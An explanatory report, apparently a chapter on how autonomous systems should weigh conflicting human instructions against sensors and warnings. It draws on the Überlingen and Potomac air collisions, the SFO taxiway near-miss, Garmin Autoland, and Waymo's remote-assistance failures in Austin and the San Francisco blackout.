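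If a second model grades the answers, the developer should compare its grades with a person's. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) tested models on writing up data that contradicted what they had learned. The grading model that agreed best with people scored these texts only 0.05 points lower, on a five-point scale, than texts based on true data. Another grading model's scores dropped three to four times as much.

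A developer could test the payroll agent on a copy of the database with two messages from Dana, one saying that payroll is running and one saying that it has finished, and try each message once when it is true and once when it is false. In all four tests, the agent should check the job's status before it changes a table. If the status tool is unavailable, it should wait or ask someone else, because a short delay does far less harm than changing the table during payroll.

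## Settling conflicts between human controllers and automatic warnings

An airliner's crew may have less than a minute to choose between a controller's instruction and an automatic warning, so they cannot wait and check as an agent could with two conflicting messages about payroll. Aviation rules therefore specify in advance which source prevails. The present rule followed a 2002 collision between two aircraft over Überlingen, in southern Germany, that killed 71 people.

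Nearly all of the evidence from aviation concerns messages to human crews, who need seconds to understand a message and move the controls, and can search only part of the sky at a time. Software has different limits, so figures for reaction times and visual search do not apply to an autonomous aircraft or car. However, one source may still send a vehicle a message without information about what another source has just sent it, and two vehicles may still have to choose compatible maneuvers.

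### How a crew learns what it cannot see

A controller can give a traffic advisory by radio, such as "traffic, two o'clock, five miles, westbound, 6,000 feet". The clock position is the direction in which the pilots should look, relative to the aircraft's nose. Before departure, crews read written notices called NOTAMs about conditions that last for hours or weeks, such as a closed runway or a crane near an airport.

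The third source is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, TCAS, a computer on board that works independently of the controller. The German accident investigation bureau describes it in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), its report on the Überlingen collision. An encounter proceeds as follows:

1. TCAS sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft. From the replies it works out each one's distance, direction and, if the transponder reports it, altitude.
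2. When a collision may be 20 to 48 seconds away, TCAS issues a traffic advisory. A voice calls "traffic, traffic" and a yellow circle marks the other aircraft on a display. The pilots look for it but should not maneuver on this message alone.
3. If the danger grows, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb". When both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers coordinate, so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".
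4. The pilot has five seconds to switch off the autopilot and start the maneuver, normally at 1,500 feet per minute.
5. If that is not enough, TCAS can call for 2,500 feet per minute, and it assumes a reaction within 2.5 seconds. Under some conditions it can also reverse the direction.
6. After "clear of conflict", the crew returns to its assigned altitude and tells the controller.

A traffic advisory leaves the decision to the crew, but crews must now obey a resolution advisory, so it is a command despite its name.

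### Where the eightfold figure comes from

Pilots often miss other aircraft when nobody tells them where to look. Australia's transport safety bureau, ATSB, says its predecessor concluded in 1991 that visual search without an alert was "completely unsuitable" as the main way to keep scheduled flights apart. Writers on aviation safety often say that an alert makes the search eight times as effective. That number comes from two sets of flight tests at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US research center.

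*Unalerted Air-to-Air Visual Acquisition* (Andrews, 1991) reports the tests without alerts. In 1986, 24 private and commercial pilots each flew a small airplane on a 45-minute trip in New England, with a safety pilot beside them. The participants believed the study was about workload in general. Up to three times per flight, a second airplane crossed their path 500 feet above or below. *Air-to-Air Visual Acquisition Performance with TCAS II* (Andrews, 1984) covers pilots who had an experimental TCAS and knew they should use it.

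| | Without alerts | With TCAS |
|---|---|---|
| **Airplane the pilots flew** | Beech Bonanza | Cessna 421 |
| **Airplane they had to find** | Cessna 421 | Beech Bonanza |
| **Staged encounters** | 64 | 66 |
| **Encounters in which the pilot saw the other airplane** | 36 (56%) | 57 (86%) |
| **Fitted search effectiveness, β** | 17,000 | 140,000 |

The share of airplanes seen rose by about half, while the eightfold gain is in the last row. In Andrews's model, the chance of seeing the other airplane in time is

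$$P = 1 - e^{-\beta Q}$$

where $Q$ grows with how large the airplane appears and how long it stays in view, and $\beta$ measures how well the pilot searches. One second of alerted search is worth about eight seconds of unalerted search. The earlier report has a simple explanation: an alert roughly doubles the time a pilot spends looking outside and cuts the area to search to about a quarter.

Multiplying $\beta$ by eight raises the chance of missing the airplane to the eighth power. Andrews estimates that an unalerted pilot has a 33% chance of seeing a small airplane at least 12 seconds before collision when it is closing at 240 knots and visibility is 20 nautical miles. The chance of a miss is then 67%, and 0.67 to the eighth power is about 4%, so an alerted pilot would have about a 96% chance of seeing it in time. At 360 knots, by the same calculation, the alert raises the chance from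 14% to 70%. Both results slightly overstate the alert's benefit because they assume that it arrives at the start of the search.

An alert helps a pilot least when the other aircraft is very hard to spot. In Andrews's model, a single alerted pilot at 250 knots has only a 37% chance of spotting a small airplane head-on 15 seconds before impact.

The eightfold figure also comes from comparing separate tests with different pilots and airplanes, not from a controlled experiment. The 24 pilots without alerts did not know at first that the other airplane would cross their path on purpose, and only two worked it out, after their third encounter. Pilots testing a collision warning system, by contrast, have good reason to expect traffic. The exact size of the effect is therefore uncertain, though its direction is hardly in doubt.

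The factor does not apply to a drone whose cameras search every direction at once. Such a drone could still use a controller's advisory to point a zoom lens, or to accept a fainter detection in the part of the sky the controller indicates, but its builder would have to measure how much this helps.

### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet flying west and a Boeing cargo jet flying north were both at 36,000 feet, under the control of Zurich. One controller was handling the entire airspace from two workstations. At 21:34:42 UTC, 50 seconds before the collision, both TCAS computers called out traffic. BFU's reconstruction from the flight recorders, radio recordings and TCAS memory gives this sequence:

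| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| **50** | Both crews hear "traffic, traffic". The jets are 9.9 nautical miles apart. |
| **43** | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet because of crossing traffic. The call takes almost eight seconds. |
| **36** | The Tupolev's pilot pushes the nose down. At the same moment, TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. |
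| **34** | The Boeing's captain has switched off the autopilot and begins to descend. |
| **33** | The Tupolev's copilot points out the order to climb. The captain replies, "He is guiding us down." |
| **30** | The Tupolev's pilot pulls back on the controls, and the descent stops getting steeper. |
| **29** | The controller, who has had no reply, repeats the instruction. The crew acknowledges it. |
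| **27** | The Tupolev's pilot pushes the nose down again. |
| **22** | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster. |
| **13** | The Boeing's crew reports a "TCAS descent". The controller does not notice the call. |
| **8** | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster. The copilot mentions it again. |
| **0** | The jets collide at 34,890 feet. |

The controller never knew that TCAS had ordered the Tupolev to climb. TCAS did not send its orders to the ground, so the controller depended on the crews to report them by radio. The Tupolev's crew did not report theirs. The Boeing's crew reported theirs 23 seconds after receiving it, once the copilot was back from the lavatory and the frequency was free. By then the controller was dealing with a delayed Airbus on another frequency, and the Airbus's transmission overlapped with the Boeing's.

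After repeating the instruction, the controller told the Tupolev's crew that the other jet was at two o'clock and 36,000 feet. It was actually ahead to the left and already descending. The Tupolev was descending too, and the message gave its crew another reason to think the danger was above them, even though their navigator had just said the other jet would pass beneath them.

The Tupolev crew's written rules were unclear about whether to obey the controller or TCAS. The flight manual described following controllers' instructions and watching the surrounding airspace as the most important tool for avoiding collisions, but it also prohibited maneuvers against a TCAS order. International rules told pilots to avoid such maneuvers but also let them use their best judgment, and the manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control. The Boeing's operator had a clearer rule,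 which was never to maneuver against a TCAS order.

### Why a fixed order can beat good judgment

In October 2002, the BFU recommended that crews be required to follow TCAS even if a controller tells them to do the opposite. Code7700's *case study dhl 611 & bashkirskie avialinii 2937*, a page on a pilot's website, notes that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body that sets aviation standards, adopted that order of precedence. A crew may depart from a resolution advisory if following it would endanger the aircraft, but even then it must not maneuver in the opposite direction.

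The controller's instruction was late but not foolish. By the time of the collision, the Tupolev had descended 1,110 feet, so it would have passed well below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. The four combinations of choices show what went wrong:

| | Boeing follows TCAS and descends | Boeing stays level |
|---|---|---|
| **Tupolev follows TCAS and climbs** | They pass safely | They pass safely |
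| **Tupolev follows the controller and descends** | They collide | They pass safely |

Each crew followed instructions from a source it trusted, and their actions were fatal only in combination. Better judgment by one crew would not reliably have prevented the accident, because the right move depended on what the other crew was about to do. If crews decide case by case, and each independently follows TCAS nine times out of ten, then in 18% of encounters one crew will follow it and the other will not. This never happens if both crews always obey a fixed rule about which source takes priority.

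This argument shows only that all crews should follow the same rule, and it would also support always obeying the controller. The reason to put TCAS first is that it gives both aircraft coordinated orders at the same time. The Zurich controller had spoken to only one of the two crews, using a radar picture that refreshed every 12 seconds. A controller may know more about other traffic, such as a third aircraft, but there is seldom time to use that knowledge once TCAS gives an order. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization, found in simulations that the jets would have stayed safely apart if both crews had followed their first TCAS orders.

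The rule for pilots needs a matching rule for controllers. Once a pilot reports a resolution advisory, the controller must stop trying to change that aircraft's path until the pilot reports returning to the earlier clearance. This rule already existed in 2002, but it could not work unless the pilot reported the advisory. BFU therefore also recommended sending TCAS advisories to controllers automatically. A designer who ranks two sources of instructions must likewise ensure that the lower-ranked source is notified at once when the vehicle is following the other.

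### Where the rule breaks down

A fixed order of priority between controllers and automatic warnings works only if pilots follow it. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) compares pilots' recorded responses with the response that TCAS assumes. Only 13% of responses were as quick and strong as assumed. In 63%, pilots maneuvered in the right direction but too slowly or gently, and in 24% they went the opposite way. Some of those pilots had probably seen the other aircraft and judged that there was no danger. Training and software have changed since the data were collected, so today's rates may differ.

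Even a good response can fall short of the assumption. BFU judged that the Boeing's crew had reacted correctly, but the crew's first push changed the vertical acceleration by about 0.1 g, where TCAS procedures call for 0.25 g. The jet took about 12 seconds to reach the required rate of descent. According to US guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, hesitating because of a controller's clearance can cancel TCAS protection altogether, and a crew that does not respond "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation."

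When one crew flies against its TCAS instruction, the system can reverse the other aircraft's instruction. The version on both jets at Überlingen could do this only if, among other conditions, the aircraft to be told to climb was already more than 100 feet above the other. Both jets were descending at similar rates and stayed too close in altitude, so TCAS told the Boeing's crew to "increase descent" instead of giving the "climb" instruction they needed. According to Eurocontrol's analysis, a software change that engineers had developed before the accident would have produced a reversal, and the jets would have missed each other if the Boeing's crew had obeyed it.

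Engineers proposed a further revision in 2004, which MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) helped to evaluate. The FAA says the resulting version, 7.1, improves reversals when two aircraft chase each other vertically. Version 7.1 also replaced "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off", so that crews would not have to work out which way to adjust.

A rule of precedence also cannot help when TCAS gives no order. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft whose transponder is off, and it gives no order to avoid one that does not report its altitude. Near the ground, where an order to descend could cause a crash, it gives no climb or descend orders. The Tupolev's version stopped giving them below 900 feet when the aircraft was descending and below 1,100 feet when it was climbing. Where TCAS and the ground-proximity warning conflicted, the Tupolev's manual put the ground warning first.

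### The collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet about to land collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The aircraft were about 300 feet up, far below the height at which TCAS issues avoidance instructions. The jet's crew received a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision, but this type of alert only prompts pilots to look for other aircraft.

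Keeping the aircraft apart therefore depended on the controller and on what the helicopter crew could see. The controller had told the crew about the jet, and the crew had replied that it had the traffic in sight and would stay clear. This was alerted search, which did so well in the daytime tests in New England. But at night, against city lights and with several aircraft approaching, a crew can mistake another aircraft in roughly the right place for the one the controller described, and the controller can't tell from a reply of "in sight" which one the crew has seen.

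The controller then told the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but the crew was transmitting at that moment and may have missed those words. AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* lists the blocked transmission as a contributing factor, along with the helicopter flying above its route's altitude limit and the limitations of both aircraft's collision-avoidance systems. In *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), the NTSB emphasized failures by the FAA and the Army in airspace design, oversight and risk management. Both a better message and a helicopter route that did not pass so close beneath landing jets would have helped.

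According to FLYING's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision*, ADS-B In is at the top of the board's recommendations. This equipment receives the positions that other aircraft broadcast and can show them to the crew, which would supply the missing fact without a controller having to say it. But it also adds symbols to a cockpit where two pilots are already busy, and they can overlook information that is in front of them.

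### A notice on page 8

On the night of 7 July 2017, an Air Canada Airbus with 140 people on board had clearance to land at San Francisco on runway 28R, the right-hand of two parallel runways. The left runway, 28L, was closed and its runway lights were off. The crew mistook 28R for 28L and lined up with the taxiway to the right of 28R, where four airliners were waiting to take off. The Airbus descended to about 60 feet above the ground and passed over two of them before it climbed away.

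The crew had received notice of the closure, which would have explained what they saw. The notice was on page 8 of a 27-page briefing, and a message sent to the cockpit during the flight repeated it. Neither pilot remembered it during the approach because it had reached them among so many other facts.

A simple relevance filter might not have kept the notice of 28L's closure. The best plan was to land on 28R whether or not 28L was open, so a filter that keeps only facts that change the plan would have discarded the notice. But the closure changed how the airport looked. Anyone who filters facts for an autonomous system should therefore also keep those that change how the system should interpret its sensors. Software can read all 27 pages without fatigue, but it still has to infer that a closed runway may mean a missing row of lights.

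The pilots also sensibly asked the controller to confirm that they could land, because they saw lights ahead on what they took to be their runway. The controller looked at 28R, the runway they were supposed to be approaching, and truthfully answered that it was clear. But the pilots were asking about the pavement ahead of them. "Am I lined up with 28R?" would have been harder to answer wrongly.

### An automatic landing that controllers could not direct

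Garmin's Autoland, an emergency landing system for small aircraft, reverses the usual relationship between aircraft and controller. If the pilot cannot land, it chooses an airport, flies there and lands. It was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air landed at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver.

During the flight, a synthetic voice announced on the radio that the pilot was incapacitated and gave the aircraft's position, its runway and the minutes left until landing. Controllers could hear the aircraft's plan, but Autoland does not act on spoken instructions. The controllers cleared other traffic out of the way. If a vehicle had been stuck on the runway, a controller could have had it moved but could not have told Autoland to go elsewhere.

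The aircraft's operator later explained that both pilots had been conscious. The system had switched itself on after the cabin lost pressure, and the pilots had chosen to leave it on. So the announcement that a pilot was incapacitated was wrong, though it did no harm in this case. An automatic message should state what the system has detected, such as a loss of cabin pressure, and should give a cause only when there is good evidence for it.

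### Choosing what prevails in an autonomous system

A builder has three simple rules to choose from:

| Rule | Where it suits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| **The human prevails** | The person has a fact the sensors cannot get, such as a closure that starts in an hour | The person is late, mistaken or looking at the wrong vehicle |
| **The sensor prevails** | Seconds remain, and the sensor measures the danger directly | The sensor has a blind spot, or someone forges the signal it relies on |
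| **The more cautious action prevails** | One action is clearly safer and costs little, such as waiting or taking a detour | Neither action is safer in itself, or false alarms leave the vehicle stuck |

The cautious rule is attractive for road vehicles because they can usually stop. It would have kept the Waymo car in Austin waiting behind the school bus despite the remote worker's wrong answer. But if the rule always applies, a remote worker can never release a car that has mistaken a parked bus for one picking up children. One solution is to let any single source stop the car but require stronger evidence to restart it, such as a second worker's answer or a clear view of the bus driving off. Some driverless vehicles may reject a remote worker's advice, so their sensors alone can keep them stopped.

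At Überlingen the cautious rule would not have settled the conflict, because climbing was no more cautious than descending. Two driverless cars that meet in a narrow lane have a milder version of this problem. If both wait, neither gets through, and if both reverse and then advance, they meet again. Machines that must coordinate their actions need a shared order of precedence, set in advance, that includes machines from other manufacturers.

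When only one vehicle has to decide and there is time, the software can weigh the human report and the sensor reading by their error rates, as with the blocked road that a camera showed as clear, so neither needs to take priority every time. A fixed order of priority should apply once there is too little time to get more evidence, and the builder should set that limit before deployment. For a car approaching a possible closure, the limit could be the last point at which it can still brake gently. After that point, the car should stop for either a warning or an obstacle, tell the remote worker that it has stopped, and ignore an earlier instruction to proceed.

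## Staffing a channel so that answers are right and on time

A remote worker's answer helps a driverless car only if it is correct and arrives while the car can still use it. Waymo cars waited too long for answers during a blackout in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, and one got a wrong answer about a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026.

### From the car's question to its next move

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published letters from seven US developers of driverless cars and trucks about their remote assistance. The details differ, but a typical request goes through these steps:

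1. The car's software meets something ambiguous, such as an unusual road closure. It stops, slows or keeps driving, depending on the danger.
2. The car sends a question and a view of the scene. It may also propose a plan, such as changing lanes to get around a blocked area.
3. Dispatch software assigns the question to a free assistant. At Waymo, the assistant must have passed a test for that type of question.
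4. The assistant answers, approves the plan or suggests another path.
5. The car compares the reply with what its sensors detect at that moment, then follows, delays or rejects it.

Waymo says answers take seconds on average, and that its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before anyone replies. Assistants also have other duties. After a Waymo car struck a student in Santa Monica, California, an assistant in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, according to the NTSB.

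Tesla's staff can do more than advise a car. As a last resort, they can take direct control of one that is moving at no more than 2 mph and drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that moves a stopped car forward at 2 mph, from a fast lane onto the shoulder, but it told Senator Markey in February 2026 that it had used the tool only in training.

What a vehicle does while it waits for help matters as much as how the assistant answers. Aurora says its driverless trucks pull off the freeway if nobody replies. Motional's cars usually ask for help while stationary or moving very slowly, and stay in a safe position if the connection fails. But a position that is safe for the car may still block other traffic. A Level 4 system must be able to reach a safe state without a person's help. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that a car that simply pauses in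 a traffic lane, where a human driver would not, may not deserve its Level 4 classification.

A builder should therefore choose the waiting behavior separately for each kind of question. For example:

| Question | While the car waits | If no answer comes |
|---|---|---|
| **Is the school bus's stop arm out?** | Stay stopped | Wait until the bus has clearly finished loading |
| **Can I pass this parked truck?** | Stop far enough back to let others through | Take another route |
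| **Is this traffic signal dark?** | Stop at the line | Cross in turn, as at a four-way stop, if the signal still looks dark and the way is clear |

### The school bus in Austin

Waymo had recently changed its software to keep its cars from passing school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped for a bus sometimes set off again because the software classified them as blocking the bus. Waymo finished installing a remedy on 17 November 2025.

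The January incident followed a different path. The NTSB gives this order of events:

1. At about 7:55 a.m., a westbound school bus stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street, an undivided road. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out.
2. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.
3. Three other vehicles drove past the bus in the lane next to it.
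4. The Waymo car asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
5. Another vehicle passed the bus, going the same way as the Waymo car.
6. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
7. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it did the same.

Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash. The NTSB released this account on 3 March as preliminary and has not yet determined the probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the vehicle-safety researcher Philip Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 or early 2028.

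The NTSB has since added an incident on 25 March to its investigation, the radio station Talk1370 reported. On 6 November, NHTSA began to examine whether the 2025 remedy had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that this inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had installed the remedy. According to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026), Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March.

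NHTSA has not yet established what caused the later incidents, and assistants may not have been involved in all of them. An observer on the street can't tell whether a car misjudged a bus or followed an assistant's wrong answer. Better driving software would help a car judge the bus correctly, but keeping it from following a wrong answer takes a better question, a better view or a better check on the reply.

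#### What "No" could mean

The car's question covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, that its signals were off, or that the assistant could not see any signals. Only the first two would be reasons to drive on. The form of the question also made the riskier answer as easy to give as the safer one.

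A better question would ask only about what the assistant can see: "Are the red lights flashing or is a stop arm out?" The choices could be "Yes", "No, I can see that the lights are off and the arms are folded" and "I can't tell". The car should treat "I can't tell" as "Yes". This question takes slightly longer to answer, but an assistant who has not found the stop arms can no longer release the car by answering just "No".

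#### What the assistant could see

The NTSB's account does not describe the assistant's screen. The first three vehicles passed between the Waymo car and the side of the bus with the stop arms, so they may have briefly hidden the arms. A still image could also have caught the bus's lights between flashes. And seeing other drivers pass the bus could have led the assistant to assume that they were allowed to.

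Network delay is a less likely cause. The bus's signals were already on when the car stopped and still on when the car drove past, so a view delayed by a fraction of a second would also have shown them. To identify the cause, investigators would need the images the assistant received, the time each one appeared, and the answer buttons on the screen.

#### When to get a second answer

The "No" in Austin was less cautious than the car's own reading, so a rule that restarting takes more evidence than stopping would have required a second check. Suppose that cars stop 1,000 times because they suspect active signals, that the signals really are active 600 times, and that an assistant has a hit rate of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 2%:

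| Answers received | Signals active | Signals off | Chance that the signals are active |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None yet** | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| **One "No"** | 12 | 392 | 3% |
| **Two "No" answers, with independent errors** | 0.24 | 384 | 0.06% |
| **Two "No" answers, when half of the first assistant's misses also mislead the second** | 6 | 384 | 1.6% |

One assistant who is right 98% of the time would still send the car past 12 loading buses. Adding a second assistant nearly eliminates these errors if the two make mistakes independently, but only halves them if the same hidden stop arm often misleads both. The car could therefore wait for passing traffic to clear, send new images, and ask again, which would help more than a second opinion on the old images.

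The second check takes another assistant's time, so it should apply only where a wrong answer could hurt someone and waiting does little harm. A question about a school bus meets both conditions, since the bus will usually leave within a minute or two. A question about whether a passenger has left a bag in the car doesn't need a second check, because a wrong answer wouldn't hurt anyone and the delay would matter.

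### What seven companies disclosed

Markey wrote to the seven companies on 3 February 2026. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* summarizes their letters and later correspondence:

| Company | One-way network delay (milliseconds) | Assistants' driver's license | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aurora** | Not given | US | 12-hour shifts |
| **May Mobility** | 100–140, or 500 at worst | US | About 7 hours of active work |
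| **Motional** | 300 from car to assistant, 80 back | US, with a few exceptions for disability | Not given |
| **Nuro** | 200 | US | Not given |
| **Tesla** | Not given | US, held for at least three years | About 7.5 hours of active work |
| **Waymo** | 150 from US centers, 250 from abroad | US or Philippine | About 9-hour shifts |
| **Zoox** | 333 at worst | US | Not given |

#### How much the network delay matters

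Typical delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds. Markey's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but notes that nobody has established what delay is dangerous for remote assistance. The report still regards Waymo's longer delay from the Philippines as a safety risk. The companies reply that the car does all the driving and never depends on an assistant to avoid a collision.

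The companies have the better argument when the car asking for help is stopped. Sending an image to the Philippines and an answer back takes about half a second, compared with 0.3 seconds for a US center. That difference is small when an assistant needs several seconds to look and reply, and trivial when the car waits minutes for a free assistant. The delay matters more if the car is moving, since a car at 30 mph travels 22 feet in half a second. A builder should measure the whole time from question to action, and have the car discard an answer if the scene has changed since it sent the image.

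#### Why nobody reports how often people help

All seven companies declined to tell Markey how often assistants intervene. Waymo called the figure a trade secret that would show competitors its engineering progress. It also argued that a raw count of requests would reveal little, because the car resolves most of them itself. May Mobility said companies' figures would not be comparable. Markey's office considers the number essential for judging how autonomous the cars are.

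Public figures do not show, even roughly, how often vehicles request help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty at any time, 3,000 vehicles and over four million miles a week. If each answer took 30 seconds and the assistants never paused, they could give 1.4 million answers a week, or one for about every three miles. The true rate could be a thousandth of that. Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%, but these percentages do not show whether the total number of interactions rose or fell.

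Waymo is right that a count of requests is hard to interpret, since a car that asks more may be more careful, so it should publish better figures, such as how many answers per 1,000 miles changed what the car did and what share of those answers were wrong. Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that what matters is whether the car and its assistant are acceptably safe together, and both figures would help to determine that.

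#### Whether cars ignore dangerous advice

Every company assured Markey that its vehicles would not follow unsafe advice. Waymo gave the example of a car that delayed taking an assistant's suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. Markey's report says the Austin incident casts doubt on the assurance.

The two cases differ in what the car could check. Its sensors can test a suggested path for cyclists. But the car in Austin asked about the signals because its software had low confidence in its reading of them, so it was less able to recognize that the answer was wrong. The safeguard protects best against advice that conflicts with something the car can detect, and least when the car asks a person about something it can't reliably perceive. Companies should therefore test the safeguard with wrong answers to the car's own questions as well as with unsafe paths.

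#### Licensing and training

About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driver's licenses. Markey's office objects that only a US license shows basic knowledge of US road rules. Waymo says it trains these assistants on local rules, requires good English and five years of clean driving, and has staff in the United States handle emergencies.

The Austin case does little to settle this dispute, because the assistant was in Michigan. Licensing exams test general knowledge and driving skill, but an assistant has to interpret a particular scene through a camera, so training for that task seems more relevant than a license. Waymo's trainees practice on recordings of real events and must pass a test for each type of request, and all assistants recertify every six months. Motional's training lasts about 60 days. May Mobility turns poorly handled requests into simulations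 for later practice.

Waymo scores its assistants on both correctness and handling time, and an assistant who makes a mistake loses certification until they retrain. Scoring speed can lead to more mistakes, since someone under pressure to answer quickly has less time to look for a school bus's stop arm. A company can reduce that pressure by not scoring speed on questions where a wrong answer could hurt someone. It can also add recorded scenes with known answers to the training, and score missed signals separately from needless delays.

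Fatigue is harder to judge from the letters. Aurora's shifts last 12 hours, while May Mobility's are much shorter and include a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. Neither company published error rates by hour, which would show whether the longer shifts lead to more mistakes.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a human assistant to confirm that they may proceed. During the blackout, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

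Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| **Noon** | Some signals are dark, but the cars have few problems |
| **About 3 p.m.** | Waymo starts returning cars to depots because its own facilities have lost power |
| **About 5 p.m.** | Confirmation requests rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| **About 5:55 p.m.** | Waymo suspends its ride service and speeds up the removal of cars |

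From noon to 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and in the rest, staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the car. The total includes ordinary traffic delays, so it overstates how many cars were waiting for an assistant. A summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" as stalled, but that figure is the number of stops.

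Even so, at least three Waymo vehicles got in the way of emergency services, according to SFCTA. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters heading to two fires. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the failure appeared to be in "operational management" rather than in the cars' software. Waymo's timeline supports that view, since the cars coped for about five hours and the trouble came when they needed help faster than people could respond.

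Waymo withheld the number of stops as a trade secret, then released it three weeks later. It has not published how many requests the cars sent or how long each one waited.

### How a queue gets out of hand

Some invented figures show how quickly such a backlog can form. If 70 assistants take 30 seconds per answer, they can handle 140 requests a minute. As long as fewer arrive, nearly every car gets a prompt reply. If 200 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 60 a minute, and the wait for a new request is

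$$W=\frac{(\lambda-\mu)\,t}{\mu}$$

- $\lambda$ is the number of requests that arrive per minute, here 200.
- $\mu$ is the number the staff can answer per minute, here 140.
- $t$ is how many minutes the surge has lasted.
- $W$ is the wait in minutes before an assistant takes up the request.

After ten minutes, 600 requests are waiting and a new one waits 600/140, or about 4.3 minutes. The change from normal service to this is abrupt. The first two waits below come from the Erlang formula, which call centers use to plan staffing, and assume that requests arrive at random:

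| Requests per minute | Share of staff time in use | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 93% | About 3 seconds on average |
| 137 | 98% | About 16 seconds on average |
| 200 | 100% | Over 4 minutes after ten minutes, and rising |

A manager who watches only waiting times would therefore get little warning. The number of incoming requests gives better warning, and Waymo has since introduced an alert for sudden increases in questions about dark signals. Acting early matters because a backlog takes time to clear. If requests fell to 100 a minute after those ten minutes, the staff would need another 15 minutes to catch up.

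The backlog in a real fleet is limited because a car waiting at one dark signal cannot reach the next and send another request. With 829 cars in the area over the whole period, Waymo is unlikely to have had 600 waiting at once. But every waiting car may block a lane, and Smith observed some of Waymo's cars blocking others. An assistant may then have to release the car at the front before an answer can help the car behind it.

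#### More staff or better order

Handling 200 requests a minute would take 100 assistants. A company could keep 30 trained employees on call for emergencies, which would cost less than having them on every shift. They would need regular practice, and time to log in when called. At a hearing in March 2026, city supervisor Bilal Mahmood said Waymo needed a much larger workforce for emergencies, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Waymo declined to say when its capacity would grow.

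The order of answers also matters. Smith suspects that many companies sort and assign requests poorly, which can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. An assistant who opens a request from a car that has already driven on wastes 30 seconds, so the software should delete such requests at once. It should also put a request from a car that is blocking an ambulance first. With 70 assistants, moving one request to the front delays each of the others by less than half a second.

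### One fact in place of thousands of questions

If all 7,000 crossings had led to a question, 70 assistants would have had to work nonstop for 50 minutes, giving essentially the same answer each time. Waymo says only some of them did. Still, a single message saying that the power was out there could have made most of these questions unnecessary.

The message works because it changes how likely a signal that looks dark is to be dark. Suppose a car's camera reads "dark" for 99% of dark signals and, perhaps because of glare, for 0.5% of lit ones. On an ordinary day, when one signal in 1,000 is dark, a "dark" reading is right about 17% of the time, so the car has good reason to ask. In a blackout area where 90% of signals are dark, the same reading is right 99.9% of the time, and the car can treat the junction as a four-way stop without asking.

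Waymo's remedy follows this logic. Its staff can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes Chinmay Jain, the company's product director, as saying that cars that meet dark signals in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". Unlike hiring, this addresses the cause of the surge, and it takes about the same work for 80 cars as for 8,000.

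Its value depends on how soon someone marks the region. Some signals were dark by noon on 20 December, so Waymo would have had about five hours to mark it before the surge. A company shouldn't wait for the electricity supplier, whose estimates of when power would return were too early that day. The cars' questions are an earlier sign of an outage. If assistants confirm ten dark signals within half a mile in five minutes, the software could ask a supervisor whether to mark the region.

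A wrong message sent to a whole area can also do more damage than a wrong answer to one car. If the Austin assistant's "No" had applied to every car near that bus, each one might have driven past it. A second person should therefore approve any message that releases many cars at once. The message should also have a boundary and an expiry time, and it should not override what a car's sensors clearly show, because some signals inside the area may still have power and a police officer may be directing traffic at others.

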